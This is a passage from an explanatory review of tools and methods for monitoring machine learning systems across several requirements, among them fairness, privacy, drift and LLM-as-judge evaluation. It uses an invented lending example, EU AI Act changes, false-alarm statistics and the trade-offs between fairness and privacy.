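Late technical standards were one reason for the changes. According to the amending law, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the delay made compliance more burdensome than expected. The law also removes one obstacle to fairness monitoring. Under the original Act, only providers of high-risk systems had a special legal basis for using sensitive data, such as ethnicity or health, to detect and correct bias. The new law extends this basis to organisations that use high-risk systems, and to providers and users of other AI systems. They may use the data only in exceptional cases, where strictly necessary and with safeguards. The lender could then have a legal way to check whether its model treats ethnic groups differently, although it would still have to persuade applicants to disclose their ethnicity.

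The new dates also let researchers test whether the lack of a legal duty has kept coverage narrow. Credit and recruitment models are on the high-risk list, while most systems that recommend films or predict stock levels are not. If it has, monitoring of fairness and privacy should spread faster among listed systems than unlisted ones from late 2027, but monitoring of sustainability should not. Researchers would need to start counting before then and include audits as well as software, because a provider can meet the duty with either.

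## How have monitors for several requirements been built and tested?

In 2024, Naveed and colleagues presented a prototype called MoReML (short for "Monitoring Responsible ML"). It is based on the idea that if monitors cover few requirements because covering more takes extra work, a tool that does that work should help them cover more. MoReML uses model-driven engineering, in which software generates code from an engineer's abstract description of a program. The engineer describes the monitors in a domain-specific language, and a generator turns the description into Python.

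Kourouklidis's (2023) thesis, *A model-driven engineering approach for monitoring ML model performance*, combines a domain-specific language with software that runs monitors for technical requirements. It takes this approach partly because monitoring requires data scientists and software engineers to work together. MoReML extends the approach to requirements about people.

### What the engineer writes

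A MoReML description starts by specifying the system's model type, the location of the data file, the column that holds the true outcomes, and the columns that contain categories, such as occupation. It then has one block for each monitor. The table shows the two blocks printed in the 2024 paper for the model that predicts whether an adult earns more than $50,000 a year.

| Entry | Drift monitor | Fairness monitor |
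|---|---|---|
| Interval | 3,600 seconds | 86,400 seconds |
| Active | yes | yes |
| What to watch | education | sex, with men as the privileged group |
| Metric | stability index | statistical parity difference |
| Threshold | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Requirement in words | limit on drift in education | fairness with respect to sex |
| Alert | email address and message | email address and message |

The whole fairness block takes 19 lines. An engineer using MoReML only names the metric, whereas in RTLola, the language behind FairMon, the engineer has to specify how to compute it from a stream of events.

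Validation rules then check that the description fits the language. For example, each monitor must have one requirement and one alert, and a fairness monitor needs at least one metric. The generator produces Python code that calls four existing libraries: two from IBM for fairness and privacy, Evidently for drift, and scikit-learn for model performance.

This spares engineers some easy mistakes, because whoever writes the generator has to get details like the sign of a metric right only once. For example, IBM's fairness library subtracts the privileged group's rate from the other group's. If the lender approved 62% of men and 50% of women, the library would return −0.12, and a hand-written check for values above 0.1 would not raise an alert.

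### What the generator leaves open

The generator writes the monitor's code, but a machine learning expert first has to decide that fairness matters for this system, choose statistical parity over equalized odds, and set the threshold at 0.1. With a threshold of 0.5, the code would be equally good, but the monitor would almost never raise an alert.

The printed fairness block also has no entry for how many decisions to include. Suppose each daily batch held only that day's forty applications, 28 from men and 12 from women, and everyone had a 40% chance of approval. The observed gap in approval rates would exceed 0.1 in one direction or the other on roughly half of all days by chance.

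The written requirement is separate text that repeats the threshold, so an engineer who tightens the threshold to 0.05 has to remember to edit that text too.

Practitioners in the group's survey complained about choosing metrics and thresholds, and MoReML does little to help them choose. It should help more with connecting tools and maintaining code.

Naveed originally planned five linked descriptions, covering the human-centric requirements, the technical requirements, the system's architecture, the design of the model and the context of use. The links would connect a value such as privacy to a particular camera, and the tool would highlight conflicts between requirements. The 2024 prototype has a single, simpler description. In their 2026 review, Naveed and colleagues recommend that future tools also suggest metrics and initial thresholds, based on what the system does and what happens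 when it fails. System owners and domain experts would then check the suggestions.

### Adding a third human-centric requirement

MoReML supports two human-centric requirements, fairness and privacy. Suppose the lender also wants an alert when its model uses too much energy per prediction. Somebody would have to extend MoReML as follows:

1. Add an energy monitor to the language, with its own settings and list of metrics, and add sustainability to the permitted types of requirement.
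2. Add a way to describe power readings. MoReML expects a dataset with a label column, and a power meter's log has no labels.
3. Write validation rules, for example to reject an energy monitor that has no power readings.
4. Write the template from which the generator produces the Python code. The code has to compute the energy per prediction and compare it with the threshold.

With the extension, any team could set up an energy monitor in about twenty lines. A single lender with one model would probably find it quicker to write the calculation directly in Python. The extension is worth building when many teams will use it, or when one team has many models.

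Adding respect would take the same steps, but the fourth is a problem because no library computes respect. The lender could have people measure it by reading refusal letters and marking the disrespectful ones. It could then store the share they mark and have MoReML send an email when that share passes 5%.

### The test on income data

Naveed and colleagues tested MoReML with a logistic regression model, a simple statistical classifier, trained on the Adult dataset of US census records. They set aside part of the data to stand in for production data, and gave each of the four monitors something to find:

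| Monitor | How the researchers created a violation |
|---|---|
| Drift | Added artificial drift to the education column |
| Fairness | Used data with sex and race biases |
| Privacy | Left out measures that reduce privacy risks |
| Performance | Set a high threshold for performance |

The monitors detected the violations. Detecting them is a reasonable first test for a prototype, because it shows that the generated code can load data, compute the metrics and compare them with thresholds.

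The test does not show that the monitors would find a problem nobody had anticipated. The researchers introduced the drift in the column that the drift monitor tracked. If they had altered only the occupation column, that monitor would have missed the change. The performance violation resulted from a demanding threshold, with no change in the model.

The fairness violation was also certain to appear, because about 31% of men and 11% of women in the Adult data earn more than $50,000. Even a model that predicted every income perfectly would have a gap of about 0.2, twice the threshold.

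Every run the paper reports included at least one violation, so the paper gives no false alarm rate, and a monitor that always raised an alert would have passed the same test.

One of the paper's two research questions was whether engineers can understand the language, which the researchers addressed by writing the example themselves. Naveed had planned two rounds of user studies, along with case studies in areas such as smart homes and health, and had listed savings in time and effort among the possible measures. The 2024 paper contains none of these and calls its evaluation preliminary. The claim that MoReML reduces work is plausible, but the paper does not test it.

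The prototype also handles only one model at a time, and only models that sort cases into classes. Naveed and colleagues say that all of its metrics rely on ground truth labels, even though neither the stability index nor the gap in favourable predictions uses labels in its formula. This is probably because a fairness monitor is designed to take in one dataset of predictions and another of labels. Unless the lender removed this restriction, it would have to wait up to three years for its first fairness result.

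### Separate modules on a cloud platform

Amazon SageMaker, a cloud platform for building and running models, includes a tool called Model Monitor (Nigenda, Karnin and colleagues, 2021). It checks data quality, prediction quality, bias, and changes in how much each input contributes to the predictions. A companion service, Clarify, supports the bias checks.

According to Amazon Web Services' documentation, *SageMaker Model Monitoring*, each of the four monitors runs as its own scheduled job, which compares recent traffic with a baseline and records any violations. The lender could start with data quality and add the bias monitor later without changing the first job. It would also get a separate result for each monitor, whereas in ComplAI's Trust Factor a gain in robustness can mask a loss of fairness.

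Customers still set the thresholds themselves (AWS, *SageMaker Model Monitor*). A baseline can also hide a problem the model already had. If the lender's model had an approval gap of 0.15 at release and the engineers set the limit there, the monitor would raise an alert only if the gap grew.

Amazon decides which ready-made monitors exist. Of the four, only bias is clearly human-centric. Privacy, safety and accessibility have no module.

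Amazon closed both services to new customers on 30 July 2026 and plans no new features for them, according to AWS's *Clarify availability change* and *Amazon SageMaker Model Monitor availability change*. Existing customers can keep using them as before.

AWS's *Model Monitor availability change* recommends replacing Model Monitor with a combination of open-source monitoring software and Amazon's own dashboards and alarms. The combination still covers bias, and customers can add their own metrics. It includes Evidently, the library that MoReML uses for drift. Amazon's customers now assemble a monitor from components, the kind of work MoReML's generator is meant to save.

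### A language model as the judge

MoReML and SageMaker need a formula for every requirement. A language model can instead read an output and answer written questions about it, so an engineer can cover another requirement by adding a question. For the lender's refusal letters, the questions might be whether the letter gives the main reason for the refusal, explains how to appeal, and is respectful.

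Using a judge works only for qualities that a reader could find in the output. A judge cannot detect from one refusal letter whether the lender refuses women more often than men. But the lender could compare the judge's scores for letters to women and letters to men to check whether the letters themselves differ in the qualities scored.

Language-model judges do well on concrete questions. *SLR-Eval* (2026), a benchmark for designing software specifications, had two people and several language models decide whether responses met written criteria. The two people agreed on 89.6% of 852 decisions, and a single model verdict agreed with a person's 89.9% of the time on average.

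*Judge's Verdict* (2025) also found that judges rated the accuracy of answers much as people did. Cohen's kappa was between 0.78 and 0.82 for agreement between judges and people, compared with 0.80 among people. But these figures cover only the models that had passed a test of closeness to the human average, so a similar result was to be expected.

Human and model ratings agree much less on vaguer qualities. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) compared human and model ratings of 300 samples of chatbot behaviour. The correlation was 0.60 for how guarded a chatbot was but only 0.14 for how deferential it was, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. A lender might therefore trust a model judge to check whether a letter mentions appeals but have little reason to trust its score for how respectful the letter is.

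### Which people should the judge agree with?

*Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) compared one judge with two groups of people who had rated the same 1,600 summaries of news articles. The judge's scores had an average correlation of 0.55 with those of three experts but only 0.04 with those of five crowdworkers.

Each crowdworker's ratings correlated at about 0.62 with the average of the others, so the crowdworkers weren't answering at random. The experts' ratings predicted the crowdworkers' no better than the judge's did, and a model 64 times the size of the smallest one tested did not close the gap. Unlike the crowdworkers, the experts saw each other's scores before a second round, so the difference between the two groups may not come from expertise alone.

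The lender faces the same choice. Its compliance staff might consider a letter respectful because it is formal and complete, while refused applicants might find it cold. A judge that closely matched the staff's opinions could be useless for measuring what applicants think, and a larger model would not necessarily help.

### Can judges check several requirements at once?

In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026), Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues tested something close to a monitor for several requirements. Six judges answered six yes-or-no questions about each chatbot response: whether it was a refusal, was safe, was helpful, gave an explanation, included warnings and was culturally sensitive. Some responses concerned obvious harms such as violence, while others gave advice in regulated fields such as finance or dealt with automated decisions.

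The researchers translated the responses into five languages and checked whether each judge gave the same verdict in every language. One judge's safety verdicts on the advice matched 98.7% of the time, but its agreement was only 0.09 after a correction for chance, like the one in Cohen's kappa. It had given nearly every response the same verdict, so most of its verdicts would have matched by chance. Another judge gave every piece of advice the same safety verdict in every language, so its verdicts couldn't help find unsafe advice.

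The judges also disagreed with each other. One rated most of the English advice unsafe on the grounds that a chatbot should not give such advice at all, while the other five rated most of it safe. The choice of judge could therefore determine whether a financial chatbot passes. Verdicts were more consistent for violence than for advice, and cultural sensitivity was the least reliable of the six criteria.

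This study measured consistency, not agreement with people, and some of its judges were old or small models by 2026. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested newer models and compared their judgments with human labels. Three language models were given about 5,000 judgments to make on texts ranging from chemistry answers to essays. The models agreed with the majority of human raters 70% to 80% of the time on whether chatbots' health advice met specific criteria. For essays by language learners, they chose the same level as the human label only 14% to 30% of the time, compared with 51% for a typical human rater.

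Adding a second judge may not help much. Rao and Callison-Burch also tested Jev, a model that chooses among fixed answers without writing text. When Jev was wrong but very confident, the language models gave the same answer 96% of the time, whereas independent mistakes would have matched only about half the time. More expensive models made the same errors too. If two judges both call a rude letter respectful, the lender may take their agreement as confirmation.

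### Strictness, halo effects and new versions

An LLM judge can rank outputs sensibly and still be too strict. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had 12 models grade essays by Brazilian students on a scale from 0 to 1,000. The models' scores had similar correlations with human scores, between 0.47 and 0.56, but the strictest and most lenient models differed by 219 points on average for the same essays, so a threshold chosen for one model may not work for another.

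New versions of a model can have a similar effect. Strictness changed in all five comparisons between an older and a newer model from the same company, by as much as 133 points. Suppose a judge gives the lender's letters an average of 750 for respect, and the monitor raises an alert if the average falls below 650. An update that made the judge 133 points stricter would lower the average to 617 and set off the alert, although the letters had not changed. An update that made the judge more lenient could hide a real decline in respect.

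When a judge scores several requirements together, a general impression can also affect all the scores, which psychologists call a halo effect. A rude letter might get a low mark for clarity even if it is clear. Sunkavalli found no convincing evidence that judges are worse than trained people in this respect. Asking about each criterion in a separate request cut the effect in half.

He also tested remedies. Between 30 and 100 human-scored essays were enough to correct most of the error that calibration can remove. Rescoring a fixed set of 20 essays after each update caught four of the five changes in strictness. Running the same judge several times made its scores more stable but no more accurate.

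### What does judging cost?

The figures for about 5,000 judgments come from Rao and Callison-Burch, who had language models judge one criterion at a time. The last column shows the cost scaled up to a chatbot that gives a million answers a day, each judged on five criteria.

| Judge | Cost of about 5,000 judgments | Time | Cost of 5 million judgments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | $0.06 | 29 seconds | $63 |
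| GPT-5.6 Luna | $1.83 | 14 minutes | $1,800 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | $4.16 | 105 minutes | $4,200 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | $20.48 | 16 minutes | $20,500 |

The times are only a rough guide, because the researchers sent different numbers of requests in parallel. Costs would also change with the length of the texts.

Cost is no obstacle for the lender, which would pay less than a dollar a day to check forty letters with five questions each, even with the most expensive judge in the table. The chatbot company would pay up to $20,500 a day, so it might prefer to judge a random 1% of its answers for about $205. Sampling is fine for estimating how often answers are disrespectful, but it would miss most individual cases of harm.

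Jev was cheap but not much less accurate than the language models. In 27 comparisons, it was significantly worse in four and significantly better in four. A cheap judge may therefore be good enough for requirements that a judge can assess at all.

### Does a judge remove the obstacle or move it?

Using a language model as the monitor removes the need to write a formula or program for each requirement. It can also reduce the human work of checking qualities that appear in text. Instead of marking 100 refusal letters every month, the lender's two readers could mark 100 once to check whether the model's scores match theirs, then have the model score 20 of those letters again after each update.

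The new problem is whether the score is valid. Somebody still has to word the question, set the threshold and decide whose opinion the judge should match. If the lender wants to know whether refused applicants find its letters respectful, some of those applicants have to rate letters too. The judge also has no access to what happens after an applicant opens the letter, so it can rate a letter as clear when the applicant misunderstands it.

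This is still progress for requirements such as respect, because the lender can compare the judge's ratings with people's ratings on each criterion. If the judge's ratings match applicants' ratings on whether a letter explains how to appeal but not on whether it is respectful, the lender can automate the first check and leave the second to people. A judge helps much less with well-being or accessibility, which depend on what users experience.

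### How much testing have monitors had?

In the 2026 review by Naveed and colleagues, only nine of the 78 sources that present a monitoring approach or tool evaluate it in live production. The review's detailed counts show where the evidence comes from:

| Most realistic evidence | Sources | Academic | Gray |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims only, no evaluation | 45 | 3 | 42 |
| Public dataset | 11 | 2 | 9 |
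| Private dataset | 11 | 10 | 1 |
| User study | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Live production | 9 | 8 | 1 |

A third of the academic sources include a live evaluation, but only one of the 54 gray sources does. This difference matters most for generative AI, because 46 of the 50 sources that cover it are gray and 33 are tool websites. Naveed and colleagues add that the reliability of language models as judges is still weakly evaluated across subjects and changing conditions.

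Many vendors report usage figures instead. Coralogix claims that more than 4,000 teams use it, and Superwise claims to have monitored over 10 billion predictions. These figures don't measure how well a tool detects problems, since it could process 10 billion predictions and miss most of the unfair ones.

The formal evaluations mostly measure accuracy, speed and data quality. Few measure whether a monitor helped the engineers who used it or improved business outcomes. The counts also combine monitors for one requirement with monitors for several, so anywhere from zero to nine monitors for several requirements could have had a live evaluation.

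Even these counts probably make the field look better than it is, because the review left out methods with no sign of practical use. MoReML, whose only reported test used the Adult dataset, is not among the review's 60 tools.

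## What is gained and lost when one monitor covers more requirements?

The main argument for covering several requirements in one monitor is that they affect each other. Naveed and colleagues (2024) argue that monitoring human-centric requirements works better when combined with monitoring performance and drift, and that a single tool saves engineers from managing several. They did not test either claim, but other researchers have studied how requirements interact, especially privacy and fairness.

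### Does drift make a model less private?

In *Witnessing Erosion of Membership Inference Defenses*, Na, Kim and Shin (2023) tested whether drift makes it easier to find out who was in a model's training data. They trained models with five defences, tried four membership inference attacks on each, and repeated the attacks with drifted data. The table shows the average accuracy of an attack that uses the model's confidence, compared with 50% for guessing.

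| Data | Without drift | With drift |
|---|---|---|
| Photos of objects (CIFAR-10) | 51.6% | 68.6% |
| Faces, with drift in age | 53.2% | 59.0% |
| Faces, with drift in race | 52.4% | 61.3% |
| Census records (Adult) | 49.8% | 57.7% |

No defence resisted drift clearly better than the others. But the researchers added drift only to records outside the training data, which may explain much of the effect.

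The simplest of their four attacks guesses that a record was in the training data whenever the model classifies it correctly. Suppose a model correctly classifies 98% of its training records and 95% of other records. If half of the tested records come from the training data, the attack is right 51.5% of the time. If drift then lowers the model's accuracy on the other records to 75%, the attack's accuracy rises to 61.5%, although the model reveals no more about its training records than before.

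An attacker might not need the model. *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (2024) points out that a text's date can reveal whether it was in a model's training data. An attacker who knew that the lender's training data predated the closure of a large local employer could rule out anyone who lost a job there. *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (2024) reports that current attacks are largely ineffective once researchers remove such clues from the test data.

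*Dataset Inference for Data Provenance and Privacy Auditing in Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) describes how to correct for this by running the same attack on a second model trained on entirely different data. If the attack is right 68% of the time on the first model and 65% on the second, only the three-point difference is evidence of a leak.

Drift can also make attacks harder. *Revisiting Assumptions for Membership Inference on Summary Statistics* finds that real changes over time sharply reduce the accuracy of attacks on published averages of medical data. In that setting, the attacker has a person's measurements from a different time, which may not match the ones in the study.

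The clearest risk comes from retraining a model in response to drift. *How to Combine Membership-Inference Attacks on Multiple Updated Models* (2022) explains that a model may have to fit new records very closely if they differ a lot from the old ones, which leaves the new records exposed. *Privacy Drift* (2024) found that leakage changes as a model goes through successive rounds of training. A drift alert is therefore weak evidence of a privacy problem, but the lender should repeat its privacy check whenever an alert leads to retraining. A joint monitor could do this automatically.

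### When fixing one requirement breaks another

Cresswell (2025), in *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions*, reviewed five properties: fairness, privacy, robustness, explainability and the measurement of uncertainty. For each of the ten pairs of properties, he found research in which improving one harmed the other. He looked only for harmful effects, so his review can't establish how common or how large they are.

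One of his examples is differentially private training, which limits how much any single record can influence a model. For each record, the software computes a gradient, the adjustment that would make the model fit that record better. It shrinks any gradient above a limit, then adds random noise. Records from small groups often have large gradients because the model fits them poorly. If the limit is 1, a typical majority record with a gradient of size 1 loses no influence, while a typical minority record with a gradient of size 4 loses three quarters of its influence. A lender that responded to a privacy alert by retraining its model this way could make it less accurate for minorities.

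The effect of fairness training on privacy is less clear. An earlier study, mostly of decision trees, found that fairness training made membership inference easier. Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Fairness Interventions Come at the Cost of Privacy*, trained more than 400 neural networks on photos of faces and found that the fairer models resisted existing attacks better. But they also designed an attack that compares the answers of the original model with those of the fairer one. Fairness training changes the scores of training records and other records differently, so an attacker with access to both models can more easily tell which records were used in training. If the lender replaces an unfair model, it should therefore shut off access to the old one, although an attacker may already have saved its answers.

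*Landseer* (Sharma, Torres-Arias and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 pairs of protective methods on an image classifier. In eight pairs, at least one measure of performance or protection got worse by more than 2%. The result could also depend on the order of the methods. None of the pairs included a fairness method, so the figure provides little evidence about the combination that most concerns the lender.

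Interactions are also hard to predict. Duddu, Szyller and Asokan (2023), in *SoK*, suggest that many of them arise because a protective method changes how much a model memorises its training data, but the same group's later method for predicting conflicts failed to predict the conflict in one of the pairs that Sharma and colleagues tested. The lender would do better to measure the effects before release, for example with *Amulet* (2025), a software library made for this purpose.

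All of these harms come from changing a model. A monitor that only computes metrics doesn't make the model less private or less fair, so the research better supports checking every requirement after a repair than checking them all continuously.

### Eight checks and their false alarms

Suppose the lender's monitor checks eight requirements once a month, and each check has a 5% chance of a false alarm. If the checks are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a month is

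$$1-(1-0.05)^8\approx 0.34$$

The lender would get a false alarm in about four months of the year. Drug trials have the same problem when researchers test a medicine's effect on several outcomes. According to RAPS, a society for people who work in regulation, the US Food and Drug Administration warns that the risk of a false positive grows with the number of outcomes.

The usual remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted 5% chance of a false alarm equally among the eight checks, so each gets 0.625%. The alarm limits must then be further from the normal value, and the monitor needs more data to detect the same change.

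To see how much more, suppose that single observations have a standard deviation of $\sigma$, so that the average of $n$ observations has a standard error of $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$. For a 5% false alarm rate, the alarm limits lie 1.96 standard errors on either side of the normal value. To have an 80% chance of detecting a change of size $\delta$, the new value must lie another 0.84 standard errors beyond the limit. This gives

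$$\delta=(1.96+0.84)\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{n}},\qquad\text{so}\qquad n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

At 0.625%, the limits lie 2.73 standard errors out instead of 1.96. The amount of data therefore grows by a factor of

$$\frac{(2.73+0.84)^2}{(1.96+0.84)^2}\approx 1.63$$

or 63% more for each check. If the monitor raises an alarm only for changes in one direction, the increase is 80%, because the uncorrected limit is closer to the normal value to begin with.

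A lender with equal numbers of male and female applicants and an approval rate of about 40% might expect no gap between men's and women's approval rates. To have an 80% chance of detecting a gap of 0.1, it would need roughly 750 applications without the correction and 1,230 with it. At forty applications a day, that would take 19 days without the correction and 31 with it. If the lender applied the correction but still checked after 19 days, its chance of detecting the gap would fall to 53%.

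Real checks are rarely independent. The lender's checks on drift, fairness and explanations all use the same applications, so one unusual week can affect all three. If the eight checks always raised false alarms together, the chance of at least one would be only 5%, but the engineers would get eight alerts at once. If no two checks ever raised false alarms at the same time, the chance would be 40%. The average number of false alarms is 0.4 a month in every case. The Bonferroni correction keeps the chance of any false alarm at or below 5% however the checks are related, but it is stricter than necessary when they often raise false alarms together.

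The lender could also divide the 5% unequally, for example by giving 2% to the fairness check and sharing the other 3% among the remaining seven. This would make the fairness check more sensitive and the others less so.

### What if the monitor never stops?

The 5% limit applies to one round of checks, but a monitor may run for years. *Multiple testing in multi-stream sequential change detection* (Dandapanthula and Ramdas, 2025) proves that no correction can fully solve this problem for an ordinary change detector. Suppose nothing changes and the detector raises a false alarm once every 10,000 observations on average. If an engineer waits for the first alarm and then reads the report, every change in it is false, and making the detector stricter only delays that report.

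They propose lowering the error limit in proportion to how long people expect to monitor. The lender might plan for a year of daily checks and want at most 5% of the changes it reports to be false, on average. It would set the limit at $0.05/365$, or about 0.00014 per day. If nothing ever changed, the first false alarm would come after at least 7,300 days, or 20 years, on average. Such a strict limit would also make real changes slower to detect.

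Their method gives joint monitoring an advantage because evidence about one requirement can make it easier to report a change in another. Each check keeps a running score of the evidence for a change. With eight checks and a limit of $\alpha$, a single check must reach a score of $8/\alpha$ to report a change on its own, but four checks can report changes together if each reaches $2/\alpha$. The checks don't have to be independent, but each score must remain valid even when the decision to stop depends on all the data. Separate tools that only send "alert" or "no alert" can't combine their evidence in this way.

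Some methods that limit the share of false reports are slow to detect late changes. *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* (2026), a review, describes how these methods' alarm threshold can rise over time, so that they take longer to detect a problem in the third year than the same problem in the first month.

### Using sensitive data to check fairness

Covering both fairness and privacy creates a conflict, because fairness monitoring often relies on sensitive data. Cresswell notes that collecting and storing people's group membership exposes them to leaks and hacking. Baumeister and colleagues acknowledge the reliance on sensitive data in their paper on FairMon, and they plan to add formal privacy guarantees to the tool.

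EU law restricts data on some personal characteristics more than others. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) forbids organisations to process data on ethnicity, religion, health or sexual orientation unless an exception such as explicit consent applies. Sex and age are ordinary personal data, which the lender can use with a normal legal basis. The AI Act provides a special legal basis for processing the more sensitive data to detect and correct bias, subject to safeguards.

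Under the original Act's safeguards, a provider of a high-risk system could use sensitive data only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not work. It had to control access strictly, could not pass the data to anyone else, and had to delete the data once it had corrected the bias or the retention period ended, whichever came first.

The duty to delete data suits a one-time repair better than a monitor that runs for years. To monitor approval rates, the lender needs only totals for each group, so it could add each decision to the totals and then delete the applicant's ethnicity. To monitor equalized odds, it would have to keep each approved applicant's ethnicity until the loan ended, for up to three years.

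### Checking fairness without holding the data

The lender could have a trusted third party, such as a university, hold the sensitive data. Applicants would send the university their ethnicity under a code number, and the lender would send its decisions under the same code numbers. The university would give the lender only the approval rate and number of applicants for each group. The university would need its own legal basis for handling the data, such as the applicants' consent.

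The rates would cover only the people who answered, and those who expect discrimination may be less willing to answer. Updating the results too often can also reveal individual answers. If the university updated its totals after every application, the lender could work out each applicant's ethnicity by seeing which total had increased. Monthly totals would prevent this unless a group had very few applicants.

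With encrypted computation, nobody needs to hold the answers. In one form, called secret sharing, an applicant's phone splits the answer into two numbers that look random. If the answer is 1, meaning that the applicant belongs to a minority, the two numbers might be 738 and 263, which add up to 1,001. The lender gets one number and an independent organisation gets the other. Each adds up its numbers for approved applicants, and they then add the two sums together. The last three digits of the result give the number of approved minority applicants, as long as there are fewer than 1,000. The arithmetic is exact, but the count will be wrong if people give false answers or none. The two organisations could also reconstruct everyone's answer if they secretly pooled their numbers.

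Software can instead guess people's ethnicity, for example from their surname and postcode. Suppose that a share $p_A$ of the people it places in group A really belong there, and a share $p_B$ of those it places in group B. If its mistakes have nothing to do with who gets approved within each group, then

$$\text{measured gap}=\text{true gap}\times(p_A+p_B-1)$$

With shares of 0.9 and 0.7, a true gap of 0.15 would appear as 0.09, and a monitor with a threshold of 0.1 would raise no alert. If the lender knew the two shares, it could correct for this by dividing the measured gap by 0.6, but the margin of error would also grow by two thirds.

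The software's mistakes may also be related to approval. If it recognises minority applicants mainly in poor districts, and the model refuses more people there, the monitor could overstate the approval gap. Guessing ethnicity also creates a record of it for people who chose not to disclose it.

### Fairness requirements that cannot all hold

Adding a second fairness metric can also cause a permanent alert, because some fairness criteria are incompatible. Shergadwala and colleagues cite a 2017 proof of this in *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact*, by Alexandra Chouldechova, who studied tools that predict reoffending, such as COMPAS.

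Let $p$ be a group's base rate, the share of its members who reoffend. Precision is the share of flagged people who reoffend, and the miss rate is the share of reoffenders the tool fails to flag. The tool correctly flags a share $p(1-\text{miss rate})$ of the group and wrongly flags a share $(1-p)\,\text{FPR}$, where FPR is the false positive rate, the share of people flagged among those who don't reoffend. By definition,

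$$\text{precision}=\frac{p(1-\text{miss rate})}{p(1-\text{miss rate})+(1-p)\,\text{FPR}}$$

Solving for the false positive rate gives

$$\text{FPR}=\frac{p}{1-p}\times\frac{1-\text{precision}}{\text{precision}}\times(1-\text{miss rate})$$

If precision and the miss rate are the same for two groups, only the factor $p/(1-p)$ can differ. The false positive rates must therefore differ whenever the base rates do, unless the tool never wrongly flags anyone or never correctly flags anyone.

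Here are two groups of 1,000 people, with a precision of 0.7 and a miss rate of 0.3 in both:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 500 | 300 |
| Correctly flagged | 350 | 210 |
| Wrongly flagged | 150 | 90 |
| People who do not reoffend | 500 | 700 |
| False positive rate | 0.30 | 0.13 |

A person who won't reoffend is more than twice as likely to get a high-risk label in group A as in group B, even though a high-risk label is equally reliable in both groups. A monitor set to check for equality on all three measures would keep raising alerts no matter how the model was retrained.

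The proof rules out exact equality, but a monitor with thresholds allows small differences. Suppose the tool had a precision of 0.74 and a miss rate of 0.34 in group A, and 0.66 and 0.26 in group B. The false positive rates would be 0.23 and 0.16. All three differences would be below 0.1, so a monitor with that threshold would raise no alert. If the base rates were further apart, it might be impossible to keep all three differences below the threshold, and somebody would have to decide which measure matters most.

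The base rates may also be wrong. Records of reoffending usually count arrests or convictions, so a group that the police watch more closely can have a higher recorded rate even if its members reoffend no more often than others.

### Do explanations leak training data?

The lender may want to explain every refusal, but explanations can give an attacker extra information. LIME, for example, explains a decision by slightly changing the application many times, recording how the score changes, and fitting a simple model to the results. Cresswell describes research showing that this simple model differs depending on whether the application was in the training data, and that attackers can exploit the difference. He gives no success rates, so we can't tell from his review how large the risk would be for a lender.

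Protecting privacy can in turn make explanations worse. If the lender added random noise to its explanations, an applicant who asked twice about the same refusal could get two different reasons. Cresswell also cites a study in which differentially private training made explanations much less accurate about the models' behaviour.

A monitor that computes explanations for internal use doesn't create this risk as long as outsiders can't see them. The lender could also give an attacker less information by telling applicants only the main reason for a refusal instead of showing them a full list of scores. The lender would then have to check whether applicants still understood the decision.

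### One score or separate alerts?

A composite score can hide a serious loss on one metric, as ComplAI's Trust Factor did in the invented lender example. But combining metrics also means fewer checks, and so fewer false alarms. Whether a composite score or separate checks detect more depends on the type of problem.

Suppose the lender has eight metrics with independent random errors of equal size. In one case, a single requirement gets worse by an amount that an ordinary 5% check would detect 80% of the time. In the other, each of the eight gets worse by about a third as much.

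| Design | False alarm | Detects one large decline | Detects eight small declines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight checks at 5% each | 34% | 80% | 77% |
| Eight checks at 0.625% each | 5% | 53% | 28% |
| One check of the average at 5% | 5% | 17% | 80% |

The average is poor at detecting a large decline in fairness alone, because the seven unchanged metrics dilute that decline. It is much better at detecting a small decline in all the metrics, which a faulty data source might cause. Dandapanthula and Ramdas note that methods that combine evidence can raise a general alarm sooner if they don't have to identify what changed. The lender could therefore keep a separate alert for each requirement and add one for the average, allotting it a share of the permitted false alarms.

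### Generic checks and waiting times

A generic check is easy to reuse but may flag normal behaviour as a problem. Shergadwala and colleagues interviewed a practitioner who had worked on an app that people used more at weekends. A simple drift monitor could raise an alert every Saturday, and staff tired of false alarms may start to ignore it. Comparing each Saturday with earlier Saturdays would avoid the false alarms, but somebody has to know about the weekly pattern. The lender could use the same drift formula as other companies but would have to choose its own comparison periods.

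Some metrics also take longer to produce than others. An interviewee said that customers expect every metric to update in real time, although some need much more computation than others. Waiting for repayment results causes even longer delays. If a joint monitor issued a single report only once all its metrics were ready, the slowest metric would delay the rest.

MoReML processes data in batches, which suits a daily fairness check, but a monitor for privacy attacks has to act during the attack. However, reporting totals by ethnicity immediately could reveal individual applicants' answers.

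### Who sets the priorities?

MoReML leaves this to a machine learning expert, but Cresswell recommends also involving users and the people affected. He advises organisations to rank their requirements before they build a model, decide which ones they can't compromise on, and use the ranking when requirements conflict. Agreeing on the ranking early makes it harder for a company to drop requirements that turn out to be inconvenient.

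A ranking alone doesn't settle how much of one requirement to give up for another. Suppose the lender ranks fairness above privacy, and retraining would cut the approval gap from 0.12 to 0.09 but raise the accuracy of a membership inference attack from 52% to 65%. Strictly following the ranking would mean accepting any loss of privacy for even the smallest gain in fairness. The lender could instead set a minimum standard for each requirement, for example that no known attack may be right more than 55% of the time, and use the ranking only among models that meet all the standards. If no model met them all, the choice would go back to people.

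### Keeping specialised monitors

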